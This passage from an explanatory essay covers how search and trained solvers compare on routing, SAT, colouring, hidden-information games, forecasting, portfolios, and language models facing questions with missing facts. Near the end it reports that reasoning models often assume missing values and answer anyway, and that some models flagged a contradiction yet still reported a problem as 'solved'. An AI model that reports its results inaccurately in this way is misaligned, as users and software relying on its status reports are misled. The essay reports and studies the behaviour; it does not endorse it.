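Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues tested that possibility in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* (2025). A delivery company visits many of the same shops every week, in changing combinations. To imitate this, the team fixed a list of between 200 and 10,000 locations and drew each problem's 100 customers from it. They trained four solvers on such problems and compared them with two classical ones, giving every solver 0.7, 5 or 50 seconds per problem.

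Trained solvers that finished early spent the remaining time on simulated annealing, a local search that sometimes accepts a worse route, but less often as it runs. The test therefore compared trained solvers plus search with classical search. The trained solvers also ran on a graphics processor, so equal time didn't mean equal energy use.

The trained solvers did best on delivery problems whose customers came from 10,000 partly clustered locations. The table shows how much longer their routes were than those of hybrid genetic search. Negative numbers mean the trained solvers' routes were shorter.

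| Solver | 0.7 seconds | 5 seconds | 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO (builds plans) | −2.6% | −3.9% | −3.9% |
| SGBS-EAS (builds plans, then searches and keeps training on the problem) | −2.6% | −2.5% | −4.2% |
| NeuOpt (improves a plan) | +6.1% | +0.4% | −2.0% |
| BQ (rereads the problem before each choice) | +6.2% | +3.2% | +3.1% |
| LKH3 (classical) | +0.6% | +0.4% | +0.2% |

On the other six sets of delivery problems, hybrid genetic search beat every trained solver at every time limit. On the travelling salesman problem, trained solvers beat LKH3 in one of 84 comparisons, by 0.01%. They sometimes came close, though. BQ was within 0.16% of LKH3 after 0.7 seconds on all four sets drawn from 10,000 locations, which may be close enough for an application that needs an immediate answer.

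The 4.2% win is surprising. It would mean that both classical solvers, which use different methods and finished within 0.6% of each other, stopped well short of the best routes on problems with only 100 customers. In Afifi's tests on problems of that size, ten seconds of hybrid genetic search came within about 0.01% of the best known routes, although the same algorithm had found those routes. Clustered customers may be harder for the classical solvers. Comparing their routes with proven shortest routes for the test problems would test this.

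Thyssens and colleagues also trained three of the solvers on freshly generated customers instead of the fixed list. Training on the fixed list gave better results in only 13 of 24 comparisons, and the benefit depended on the type of map. It helped in all six comparisons on maps with one group of points rotated and in five of six on maps with a hole pushed open among the points, but in only one of six on evenly scattered points and one of six on clustered ones. On one clustered set, the fixed list cut SGBS-EAS's excess from 9.5% to 1.8% but raised NeuOpt's from 2.9% to 10.0%.

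### Satisfiability and colouring

Nearly right answers are acceptable in routing but not in many logic problems. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a whole formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and at least one part of every clause must be true. Each clause has three parts in 3-SAT and four in 4-SAT. Engineers translate many tasks into SAT, including checking that two circuit designs behave identically and finding compatible versions of software packages.

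Graph colouring means giving each point in a network one of a fixed number of colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. In exam timetabling, for example, the points are exams, a link means that some student takes both, and the colours are time slots.

Focused Metropolis search is a classical heuristic for satisfiability problems. It starts from random values, then repeatedly picks a random unsatisfied clause and one of its variables. If flipping that variable doesn't increase the number of unsatisfied clauses, the algorithm flips it. Otherwise it flips the variable with a probability that, on 3-SAT, is 0.37 for one extra unsatisfied clause and 0.37² (about 14%) for two. These occasional bad steps let it escape dead ends.

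Trained solvers for SAT are usually graph neural networks. They represent the formula as a graph with nodes for the variables, their negations and the clauses, and link each clause to the variables and negations it contains. In every round, linked nodes exchange numbers and update their own. NeuroSAT, a well-known example, reads off one set of values for the variables after the last round. QuerySAT proposes values in every round and receives a measure of how badly they violate the clauses.

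### A benchmark of random problems

Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) compared trained and classical solvers on random problems of adjustable difficulty in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. For SAT, they adjusted the number of clauses per variable. A random 3-SAT clause rules out one in eight assignments, so a formula with N variables and M clauses has 2^N × (7/8)^M solutions on average. That average falls below one at about 5.2 clauses per variable, but almost no large formula has a solution above 4.267. This limit is lower because a few formulas with huge numbers of solutions pull the average up. For 4-SAT the limit is 9.931. Formulas just below the limit tend to be the hardest to solve.

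The networks trained on 168,000 3-SAT formulas and 84,000 4-SAT formulas with up to 256 variables. Skenderi and colleagues tested them on new formulas of the same sizes and on larger ones with 512 and 1,024 variables. The table gives the percentage of solvable formulas each method solved.

| Method | 3-SAT, training sizes | 3-SAT, larger | 4-SAT, training sizes | 4-SAT, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
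| NeuroSAT (trained) | 84.5 | 71.1 | 47.5 | 15.3 |
| QuerySAT (trained) | 92.4 | 89.6 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8 | 95.3 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98 | 99.8 | 95.2 | 98.6 |

On 3-SAT formulas of the sizes used in training, the best trained solver failed to solve about one solvable formula in 13, while the best local search failed on one in 5,000. On 4-SAT, the trained solver failed on a third. Earlier studies of trained solvers mostly used 3-SAT and three-colour problems, so they left out the cases where the gap is widest.

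"Solvable" here means at least one tested method found a solution. Most of those solutions came from extra-long runs of focused Metropolis search. Some solvable formulas may be missing from the count, which would make all percentages too high. The ranking would stay the same, because every method in a column has the same denominator.

The team also estimated the highest number of clauses per variable (or links per point) at which each method still solves typical large problems.

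| | 3-SAT | 4-SAT | Three colours | Five colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions run out | 4.267 | 9.931 | 4.687 | 13.669 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 4.2 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| Simulated annealing | 4.1 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| QuerySAT | 4.1 | 9.1 | at most 3.48 | at most 10 |
| NeuroSAT | 3.8 | at most 8.1 | – | – |

At 10,000 variables, the local search should solve 4-SAT formulas with up to about 98,000 clauses, and QuerySAT should solve those with up to about 91,000. On 3-SAT, QuerySAT matches simulated annealing.

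In graph colouring, the neural network rPI-GNN solved 92.5% of three-colour problems with up to 256 points, slightly more than simulated annealing at 90.3%. At 512 and 1,024 points, it solved 69.9%, while focused Metropolis search solved 99.1%. The network also trains from scratch on every problem, so it works more like a classical optimiser, and its training doesn't carry over to later problems.

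### Trained solvers also gain from more work

The trained solvers in this benchmark were slow. On one workstation, QuerySAT took an average of 134 seconds on a 3-SAT formula with 1,024 variables, while focused Metropolis search took 1.8 seconds. A graphics processor would speed up the network, but even with one, QuerySAT took 25 seconds on five-colour problems, while the local search took 0.02 seconds on a single processor.

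The neural networks were slow because Skenderi and colleagues let them run for many rounds. The team tested NeuroSAT with 32 rounds, with 512, and with twice as many rounds as the formula has variables. With the same weights, it solved far more formulas in the longer runs than in 32 rounds. Each round starts from the results of the last, so the extra rounds add serial depth, and the network is doing a kind of search. The 92.4% score therefore doesn't show what a single fast pass can do.

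Classical search also needs more steps on larger problems. The team measured how long focused Metropolis search takes to colour random networks with five colours. With an average of 12.5 links per point, the number of steps per point levels off as networks grow. At 13.0 links, it rises almost in proportion to network size. At 13.5, close to the limit, the fitted curve implies that going from 1,000 to 2,000 points multiplies the steps per point by about 230.

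### What only exact solvers provide

None of the methods in the benchmark can show that a formula has no solution. They found no solution for 13,344 of the 42,000 3-SAT test formulas of the sizes used in training. Most of these probably have none, but a failed local search can't confirm that. A network can predict that no solution exists, but it can't prove it. Skenderi and colleagues mention an earlier study in which networks predicted that graphs could be coloured with fewer colours than they need.

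Users often need to know that no solution exists. An engineer comparing two circuit designs, for example, uses a SAT solver to look for an input on which they differ, hoping there is none. In routing, the equivalent is a proof that no shorter route exists, like the one the RAND team produced for its tour of American cities.

Most exact SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what the clauses then force, and repeats until two clauses contradict each other. It then works out which choices caused the conflict, adds a clause that rules out that combination, and backtracks. *DaSAThco* (Chen and Li, 2026), which describes this loop, uses a language model to write some of the heuristics inside such a solver.

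A solver needs only one guess to show that the four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or c" and "not a or not c" cannot all be satisfied. Suppose it guesses that a is false. The first clause then forces b to be true and the second forces it to be false, so the solver learns that a must be true. Now the third clause forces c to be true and the fourth forces it to be false. No guess is left to undo, so the solver has ruled out all eight assignments.

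The clauses the solver learned form a proof, which another program can check step by step. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) use one program to fill in any steps missing from the proof and a small, formally verified checker to confirm the result. Checking time grows polynomially with the combined length of the formula and the proof, but the proof can be extremely long. Conflict-driven clause learning may need exponentially long proofs for sets of odd-or-even constraints that Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, solves quickly.

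### Programs that write specialised solvers

Answers to SAT problems can be checked, so a user can rely on them without trusting the solver's code. Relying on this, Green and colleagues had a coding agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, write a new solver from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas. The formulas in a family share an origin, such as one kind of circuit or puzzle. The agent received 80% of each family's formulas as examples, and the team kept the rest for testing.

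Each solver cost $37 on average and took an hour and a half to produce. For each family of formulas, the team compared its specialist with whichever of the last four overall SAT Competition winners did best on it. The score counted an unsolved formula as twice the ten-minute limit. The specialists scored better in 121 of the 189 families. Their average improvement was 12-fold without proof checking and 5-fold with it. A general solver that the team built from more than a hundred prototype specialists won the SAT track of the 2026 competition.

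Many specialised solvers recover the original problem from the formula and solve that instead. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard so that none attacks another. If there are more rooks than rows, it immediately reports that no solution exists and supplies a proof. The shortcut depends on what the variables stand for, which is information a general solver lacks.

In one family, the specialist scored 917 times better than the general solver before proof-checking time was counted, but more than three times worse afterward, because its proof was quick to write but slow to check. In another, the specialist scored 10,000 times worse than the general solver. The test set contained one formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, unlike any example the agent had seen. Without that formula, the specialist was 14 times better, or twice as good with checking included.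 Specialists usually fail safely, because 97% of them include some test for the expected structure and return "unknown" when a formula fails it.

Writing a solver, like training a network, is worthwhile when there are many problems to solve. In simulations with 1 to 64 processor cores, Green and colleagues found that writing a specialist was the best policy for most families once there were more than about 2,000 formulas to solve. That calculation includes time but not the $37. Specialists were less useful inside real software, where they beat the existing tools on new inputs in two of five systems, both for checking circuits. Some of the other systems reuse work from one formula to the next, which the specialists can't yet do.

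*Distribution-Aware Programming* (Koganti, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to seven types of optimisation problem. Its agent, based on OpenAI's older GPT-5.2, studies 64 sample problems, proposes a pattern they share, measures it, and writes a solver that uses it. The solver then runs without the language model. For example, in some packing problems the same scarce resource always limits the answer, so the solver can replace a general optimisation with little more than a sort. Across 21 kinds of problem, the solvers reached 97% of the best possible quality and ran 345 times as fast as Gurobi, a leading commercial optimiser.

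The team's largest speed claims come from comparisons with weak baselines. One test used problems from PACE, a yearly algorithm competition, that asked for the smallest set of points in a network such that every other point is linked to at least one of them. The team's solver took 2.9 seconds on average, while the released competition programs took 218 to 360 seconds, or 75 to 125 times as long, to find sets about 3% smaller. But when the team stopped three of the competition programs early, all three were worse than the new solver at 10 seconds and better at 30. At equal quality, the speed-up is therefore between 3 and 10 times.

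In another PACE contest, the team's solver was more than 34,000 times as fast as an entry in the exact track. Its answers were about 3% worse and came without the guarantee of optimality that the track required.

Coding agents can also improve solvers that people wrote. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes SATLUTION, an agent that repeatedly rewrites whole SAT solvers. It started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT competition, used only that year's problems as feedback, and produced versions that outperformed the 2025 winners.

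Writing a strong general solver from scratch is harder. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the problem description, examples and a checking program, but no existing solver. The agents beat the human-written programs at ordering jobs on a production line. They fell far behind on travelling salesman problems with 21,215 to 47,608 cities and on the industrial tasks of cutting glass sheets and loading trucks. These agents used three Chinese models, and the team tested GPT-6 Astra only on improving existing solvers.

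The agents improved most of the human-written solvers they started from, and many of the gains held on problems they hadn't seen. For the travelling salesman problem, they started from a mature genetic algorithm that normally keeps 300 candidate routes. None of their rewritten versions beat the team's control, which was the original program keeping only 100.

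## What happens when information is missing?

The routing and logic solvers had every distance and clause they needed, but many decisions involve missing information, which can take three forms. An opponent may know something the player doesn't, such as the cards in a poker hand. A forecaster may have too few past examples to estimate a pattern reliably. Or a question may leave out a fact needed to reach a single answer. Search still helps against hidden cards, but a crude rule can beat a full calculation when data are scarce, and long reasoning has led some language models to answer questions that lack a necessary fact.

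### Why ordinary look-ahead fails when facts are hidden

In chess, the position on the board determines which moves are best. When facts are hidden, the value of a move also depends on what the opponent has secretly done. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates this with a coin game. Player 2 chooses heads or tails in secret, and then Player 1 chooses. If both chose heads, Player 1 wins one point from Player 2. If both chose tails, Player 1 wins two. Otherwise, nobody wins anything.

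Suppose Player 1 looks ahead with a fixed belief that Player 2 chose heads with probability p. Heads then earns p points on average and tails earns 2(1 − p), so heads is better if p is above 2/3 and tails is better if it is below. If Player 1 always picks heads, an opponent who notices can always choose tails and lose nothing. Player 1's only safe strategy is to pick heads at random two-thirds of the time, which earns 2/3 of a point on average whatever the opponent does. Look-ahead from a fixed belief can't find that mixture, because when p is exactly 2/3, which is Player 2's best strategy, every mixture of heads and tails earns the same on average.

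Solving each possible case separately fails in another way, because it lets Player 1 see the coin before choosing. The best choice wins one point if the coin shows heads and two if it shows tails. When p is 2/3, the average is 4/3 points, twice what Player 1 can actually earn.

Strong poker programs avoid these errors by considering every situation the players could think possible, given what everyone has seen. In two-player Texas hold'em, there are at most about 1.6 million pairs of hands to consider. Other games have far more hidden information. The board game Stratego has over 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces. In Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board, a player often can't tell which of a million positions is the real one, and the full set that a poker-style method would need can reach 10¹⁸ positions.

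### Stratego with and without search

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. Capturing the enemy flag wins the game. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. Its move network is both a policy network and a value network. A separate belief network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. Self-play provides the correct answers for this training because the program has access to both sides' pieces.

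Ataraxos searches before each move:

1. The belief network generates complete guesses about the opponent's pieces, with likelier arrangements coming up more often.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays the game forward from these guesses for a limited number of moves, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. The network estimates the value of the positions reached, and the program averages these estimates for each candidate.
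4. The program shifts the network's move probabilities towards the candidates with higher averages, once, and picks a move at random from the result.

Unlike Monte Carlo tree search, this method builds no tree. Its last step copies one step of the program's training, and a penalty keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones. If we ignore a second, smaller penalty, a move's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(value/0.02). For example, if the network gives two moves 50% each and the simulated games rate the first 0.02 higher, the update gives them 73% and 27%. The program then favours the better move but remains unpredictable.

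The table shows how the rating changes with the number of simulated games and their length, counted in single moves by either player. Times are for one H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Search | Seconds per move | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 0.004 | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| 10 moves ahead, 200 simulated games | 0.26 | 2169 | 2153–2186 |
| 10 moves ahead, 1,000 games | 0.46 | 2189 | 2165–2215 |
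| 40 moves ahead, 200 games | 0.50 | 2189 | 2164–2216 |
| 40 moves ahead, 1,000 games | 1.26 | 2218 | 2177–2266 |

The first quarter-second of search adds 74 rating points, and another full second adds 49. The intervals for the four search settings overlap, so their order is uncertain, but all four lie above the rating of the network alone. A 123-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 67% in a match. The 123-point gain is much smaller than the 566 points Leela gained from search in chess, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Sokota and colleagues warn that the randomness in good Stratego play can compress rating differences.

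The quality of the guesses matters. When the team replaced the belief network's guesses with ones that would fit an opponent who moves at random, the rating fell from 2218 to 2148. Removing the penalty that keeps the search close to the network did far more damage, lowering the rating to 1733, which is 362 points below the network with no search. The simulated games assume that both sides play like the network, so an unrestrained search picks moves that exploit the network's quirks and fail against other opponents.

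The full system beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. But much of its strength comes from the network. Sokota and colleagues put the total training cost below $8,000 and estimate that DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind, cost $3 million to $4.5 million. DeepNash did almost no search and lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at the 2023 world championship.

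The most direct comparison of play with and without search against a person comes from Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side. The belief network was still training when the matches began, so the move network first played without search. It won 50-game series against the players ranked third and fourth in the world, then beat Niemeijer, ranked first, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. After search was added, the system beat him in a second series with 31 wins, 14 losses and 5 draws. Counting each draw as half a win, its score against him rose from 55% to 67%.

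Both versions of the program used the same starting arrangements, so Niemeijer had already played against them by the second series. The result may therefore understate what search added. But 50 games is a small sample. If search made no difference and the games were independent, a gain this large would still happen about one time in ten. The rating tests are better evidence that search helps.

The same method worked in two card games. In Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, the average score rose with each additional player who used search. In the Chinese game dou dizhu, the network alone beat the previous best program by 0.152 points a game, and adding search raised the margin to 0.199.

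Using a single update also limits how much extra time can help. Kubicek and colleagues kept training the network during play, starting from the situation it faced, a method called test-time training. They gave the opponent's network the same extra computation for general training. In their large test games, every version of test-time training beat their implementation of the single update. In Battleship, it won over 80% of games against an opponent without it, while the single update gave only marginal gains. In small games where the starting strategy was already strong, however, the extra training sometimes made the program slightly easier to exploit.

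### Fog of War chess at different time limits

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to and win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, describe Obscuro, which relies on search much more than Ataraxos does. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million. Before each move, it samples at most a few hundred of them and builds a tree of possible continuations.

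Obscuro then looks for a strategy for each side such that neither player could do better by changing only their own. It extends the tree where those strategies are likely to lead, recalculates, and repeats until time runs out. To keep the tree small, it drops positions that matter only through long chains of "I know that you know that I know". Dropping them can go wrong in theory but has worked well in practice. Obscuro takes its position scores from Stockfish 14, which judges each position as if both players could see the whole board.

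Running on consumer hardware, Obscuro won 97 of 100 completed games against players of varying strength and beat the top-ranked player 16 games to 4. Zhang and Sandholm also ran 10,000-game matches between versions with different time limits. The last column converts each score into Elo points.

| Seconds per move | Score against the version with half the time | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
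| 1/8 | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/4 | 56.5% | 45 |
| 1/2 | 56.7% | 47 |
| 1 | 54.0% | 28 |
| 2 | 53.7% | 26 |
| 4 | 52.3% | 16 |
| 8 | 52.4% | 17 |
| 16 | 52.3% | 16 |

Doubling the time from a sixteenth of a second adds about 45 points, while doubling it from 8 seconds adds about 16. Each row has a random error of about 3 points, so the gains clearly shrink as the time increases, but there is no clear difference among the last three rows.

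Together, the eight doublings add about 240 points for 256 times as much thinking. Zhang and Sandholm also replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a simple formula that counts pieces and visible squares. At five seconds a move, the original version scored 81.9% against this one, a lead of about 262 points. A good learned evaluation therefore added about as much strength as all eight doublings. The simple-formula version still scored 55% against the best earlier program, so the new search method also mattered.

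### Too little data

Forecasting has no opponent, but the forecaster has to estimate the pattern from past examples. A flexible method can use every detail of those examples, including details due only to chance.

Suppose a baker has two shops that sell an average of 100 and 104 loaves a day, each with a standard deviation of 20. The baker doesn't know these averages and has to estimate them from past sales. A full model estimates each shop's average from its own records, while a simple rule uses the average of all the records for both shops.

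The full model has no systematic error, but its estimates vary a lot depending on which days are in the sample. The variance of each estimate is 20² divided by the number of days, n, or 400/n. The simple rule has a systematic error of 2 loaves, which adds 2² = 4 to its squared error, but it has twice as many records, so its variance is only 200/n.

| Days of records per shop | Squared error of the full model | Squared error of the simple rule |
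|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 24 |
| 50 | 8 | 8 |
| 100 | 4 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 4.2 |

With fewer than 50 days of records, the baker does better by ignoring which shop the sales came from, even though the information is free and relevant. Statisticians write the general rule as:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is systematic error, variance is how much estimates change from sample to sample, and noise is unpredictability that no method can remove. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) illustrate the tradeoff between bias and variance with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to random samples of 30 days. More complex curves always fitted the sampled days better, but a fairly simple one, a degree-4 polynomial, best predicted the other days.

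### Take the best

Gigerenzer and Brighton use this argument to defend a rule called "take the best", which chooses between two options using one good reason. To guess which of two cities is larger, it checks clues in order of reliability, such as whether the city has a top-league football team. A clue's reliability is the share of past comparisons it got right, counting only those where the two options differed on it. If only one city has a team, the rule picks that city and ignores the remaining clues. If both or neither have one, it moves on to the next clue.

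In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take the best on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, economics and other fields. One task was to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They compared the rule with multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every clue, and with tallying, which gives every clue the same weight. For each data set, they set up each method on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

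| Method | Clues used per decision | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 2.4 | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 68% |

Regression fitted the known half of the data better than the two simple rules but predicted the other half worse. The margin is only three percentage points, though, and ordinary regression is a weak baseline when data are scarce. Statisticians have long used versions that shrink the weights to reduce variance, accepting some bias in return, as the simple rules do.

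In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues tested the take-the-best heuristic against stronger methods, including a small neural network, on comparing city populations. Take-the-best matched or beat the other methods when they were trained on up to 40% of the cities and lost when they were trained on more. Brighton then pointed out that the test cases included the training cases, which favours methods that memorise. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best won at every sample size.

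Simple rules can also predict worse than more complex ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a version that takes more computation because it orders its clues to allow for overlap between them. The adjusted version predicted better in one artificial data set and worse in another, and almost all of the difference came from variance. They also report that early work found tallying does well when the outcome is hard to predict, the clues overlap, and there are at most about ten cases for each clue. These conditions usually don't all hold for a forecaster with millions of records and a stable pattern.

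### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

Investors face the same tradeoff. In 1952, Harry Markowitz showed how to calculate the mix of assets with the best balance between return and risk. For 25 assets, the calculation needs 350 estimates, 25 for expected returns and 325 for how the returns vary and move together. The alternative is to put an equal share of the money in each asset, which needs no estimates.

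*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 optimising models on seven data sets, always estimating from past returns and judging by later ones. No model consistently beat equal shares on any of the three measures, which covered return relative to risk and the amount of trading. Using figures calibrated to the US stock market, the paper also estimated that with 25 assets, optimisation would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares.

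Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test with data up to 2023, which include the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. They re-estimated each portfolio every month from the previous ten years of data and deducted a trading cost of 0.5% of the value of each trade. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above the risk-free rate by its standard deviation, for equal shares and for Markowitz's original method. In the "with hindsight" column, the optimiser had access to the same returns it was judged on.

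| Assets | Equal shares | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised from past data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors | 0.219 | 0.486 | 0.140 |
| US industries | 0.221 | 0.547 | 0.065 |
| National stock markets | 0.092 | 0.273 | 0.044 |
| US market and two factor portfolios | 0.152 | 0.171 | 0.124 |
| US market and 20 portfolios sorted by company size and value | 0.189 | 0.479 | 0.263 |
| The same 20 portfolios, US market and three factor portfolios | 0.194 | 0.695 | 0.422 |

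With hindsight, optimisation beats equal shares on every data set, sometimes by a factor of three. With only past data, it loses to equal shares on four of the six. In the last column, only the loss on US industries and the win in the last row are statistically significant at the 5% level. Gelmini and Uberti found no strategy that beat equal shares on every data set and measure, but more strategies won in some cases than in 2009. The most frequent winner was a similar strategy that gives each asset an equal share of the risk. Using longer histories or holding each portfolio for a year didn't produce a consistent winner either.

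Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek objected that the 2009 test put optimisation at a disadvantage. Its optimised portfolios targeted much higher returns than equal shares, which magnified the estimation errors and led to heavy trading. When Kirby and Ostdiek set the optimiser to target the same return as equal shares, optimisation outperformed equal shares on most of the monthly data sets.

Equal shares can also be the right answer. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) shows that an equally weighted portfolio has the lowest risk when the sum of an asset's variance and its covariances with all the others is the same for every asset. Many real data sets come close to meeting this condition. The paper also reports that optimised weights become more competitive over longer horizons, where patterns in the data are more persistent.

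*The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) reviews a 2012 proof about investors who choose the portfolio that does best in the worst case. As their uncertainty about the distribution of future returns becomes extreme, their best portfolio also approaches equal shares. Equal shares are not necessarily best for someone who knows the true distribution, as the "with hindsight" column shows.

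### Questions with a missing fact

Sometimes the right response is to say that a question can't be answered. One example is "James runs 3 sprints several times a week, and each sprint is 60 metres. How far does he run in a week?" This has no single answer because "several times" is not an exact number.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made 582 questions of this kind by removing one number from school mathematics problems and checking by hand that the rest didn't determine the answer. They gave the questions to language models that reason at length before answering and to others that answer quickly. The table shows the share of questions on which each model pointed out the gap and declined to answer or asked for the missing fact, and the average length of its responses.

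| Model | Type | Declined | Tokens with a missing fact | Tokens on the complete question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | quick answer | 54.5% | 103 | 156 |
| GPT-4o | quick answer | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| o1 | reasoning | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

The five quick-answer models declined to answer between 44% and 55% of the time, so they missed about half of the gaps. Most of the reasoning models did worse and wrote two to four times as much as they did on complete questions. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. The exception, o1, did slightly better than any quick-answer model but used eight times as many tokens as Gemini 1.5.

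*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on a wider range of questions, including ones with false assumptions and outdated information. Across 20 data sets and 20 models, reasoning training reduced appropriate refusals by 24% on average.

Models often notice when information is missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often models recognised that information was missing and how often they declined to answer. The models they tested declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. They then trained two of the models on such questions. After training, one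 of them, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, recognised the missing information in its reasoning 77.8% of the time but declined only 63.6% of the time. When it did not decline, it typically assumed a value for the missing fact and carried on.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with quick-answer versions of the same models, which is a cleaner test of what reasoning training does. All the models received a warning that information might be missing. The quick-answer versions were better at declining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were worse at declining. The reasoning models needed at most about the first quarter of their text to identify that information was missing, so most of what followed was unnecessary.

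Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave similar questions to people and analysed answers from 83 of them. The participants spotted unanswerable questions more often than the models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones.

The models probably behave this way because their training mostly rewarded correct final answers to questions that had one, so declining earned no reward. Both teams changed the reward. Gu and colleagues trained models to state whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it isn't. After this training, models that recognised a gap declined nearly every time. Tsvilodub and colleagues penalised reasoning that continued after the model had settled whether information was missing. Four small models improved their refusals by 14.7% on average and wrote 44% less. Both methods also have to penalise unnecessary refusals, because a model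 that always declines would get a perfect score on the unanswerable questions.

Extra reasoning can also help a model find a gap. *DiscoBench*, described in *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), tests whether models notice during a multi-step search that a request could refer to several things. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro caught 37.2% of these ambiguities at medium reasoning effort and 47.3% at high effort. Noticing them requires comparing several candidates, while a missing number in a school problem is visible almost at once.

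The newest models are much better at rejecting bad questions. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems containing a contradiction, along with valid versions of the same problems. In one contradictory problem, the data imply that the end of a beam lifts by 3.49 millimetres, but a gauge shows that it moved down by 2.84 millimetres. The instructions did not mention that a problem might be flawed, and each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve".

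GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems. The older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 3. Solving skill alone doesn't explain these differences, because GPT-5.5 solved 16 of the 25 valid problems to Opus 4.8's 19 but rejected 28 of the impossible ones.

Between them, three other recent Claude models failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those replies, the model described the contradiction, solved a corrected version of the problem, and still reported "solved". An engineer who reads the whole reply may find that useful, but software that reads only the status would pass on the answer as a solution to the original problem.

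The wording of the options also matters. Yang and Wang retested four models from one provider, replacing the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

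## What happens when the problem changes?

A problem can contain every fact it needs and still differ from the ones a system learned on. How much this drift matters depends on what has changed. A parcel firm with a route planner could meet at least four kinds:

| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | The firm gives every customer a new reference number | Distances, rules and goal |
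| Starting conditions | The depot moves across town | Rules and goal |
| Goal | Drivers must finish as early as possible instead of driving the fewest miles | Map and rules |
| Size | 20 customers become 200 | Rules and goal |

A hand-written local search can handle most of these changes because it reads the distances, the depot and the list of customers each time it runs. It takes longer on the larger map, and a programmer has to replace the formula that scores a plan to suit the new goal. A trained solver's weights are fitted to the old conditions, unless its developers varied those conditions in training. NeuroSAT, for example, solved a much smaller share of 4-SAT formulas when they were larger than those it had trained on.

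But most strong search programs also have a learned component, usually a network that evaluates positions, and drift can affect it even if the rules never change.

### A chess network in unfamiliar positions

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested a chess transformer with about 270 million parameters on new starting conditions and a new goal. They trained it on the positions in ChessBench, each labelled with the one move that Stockfish 16 scored highest. The network reads the current board as text and gives a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves. They played the most likely move, even if it was illegal.

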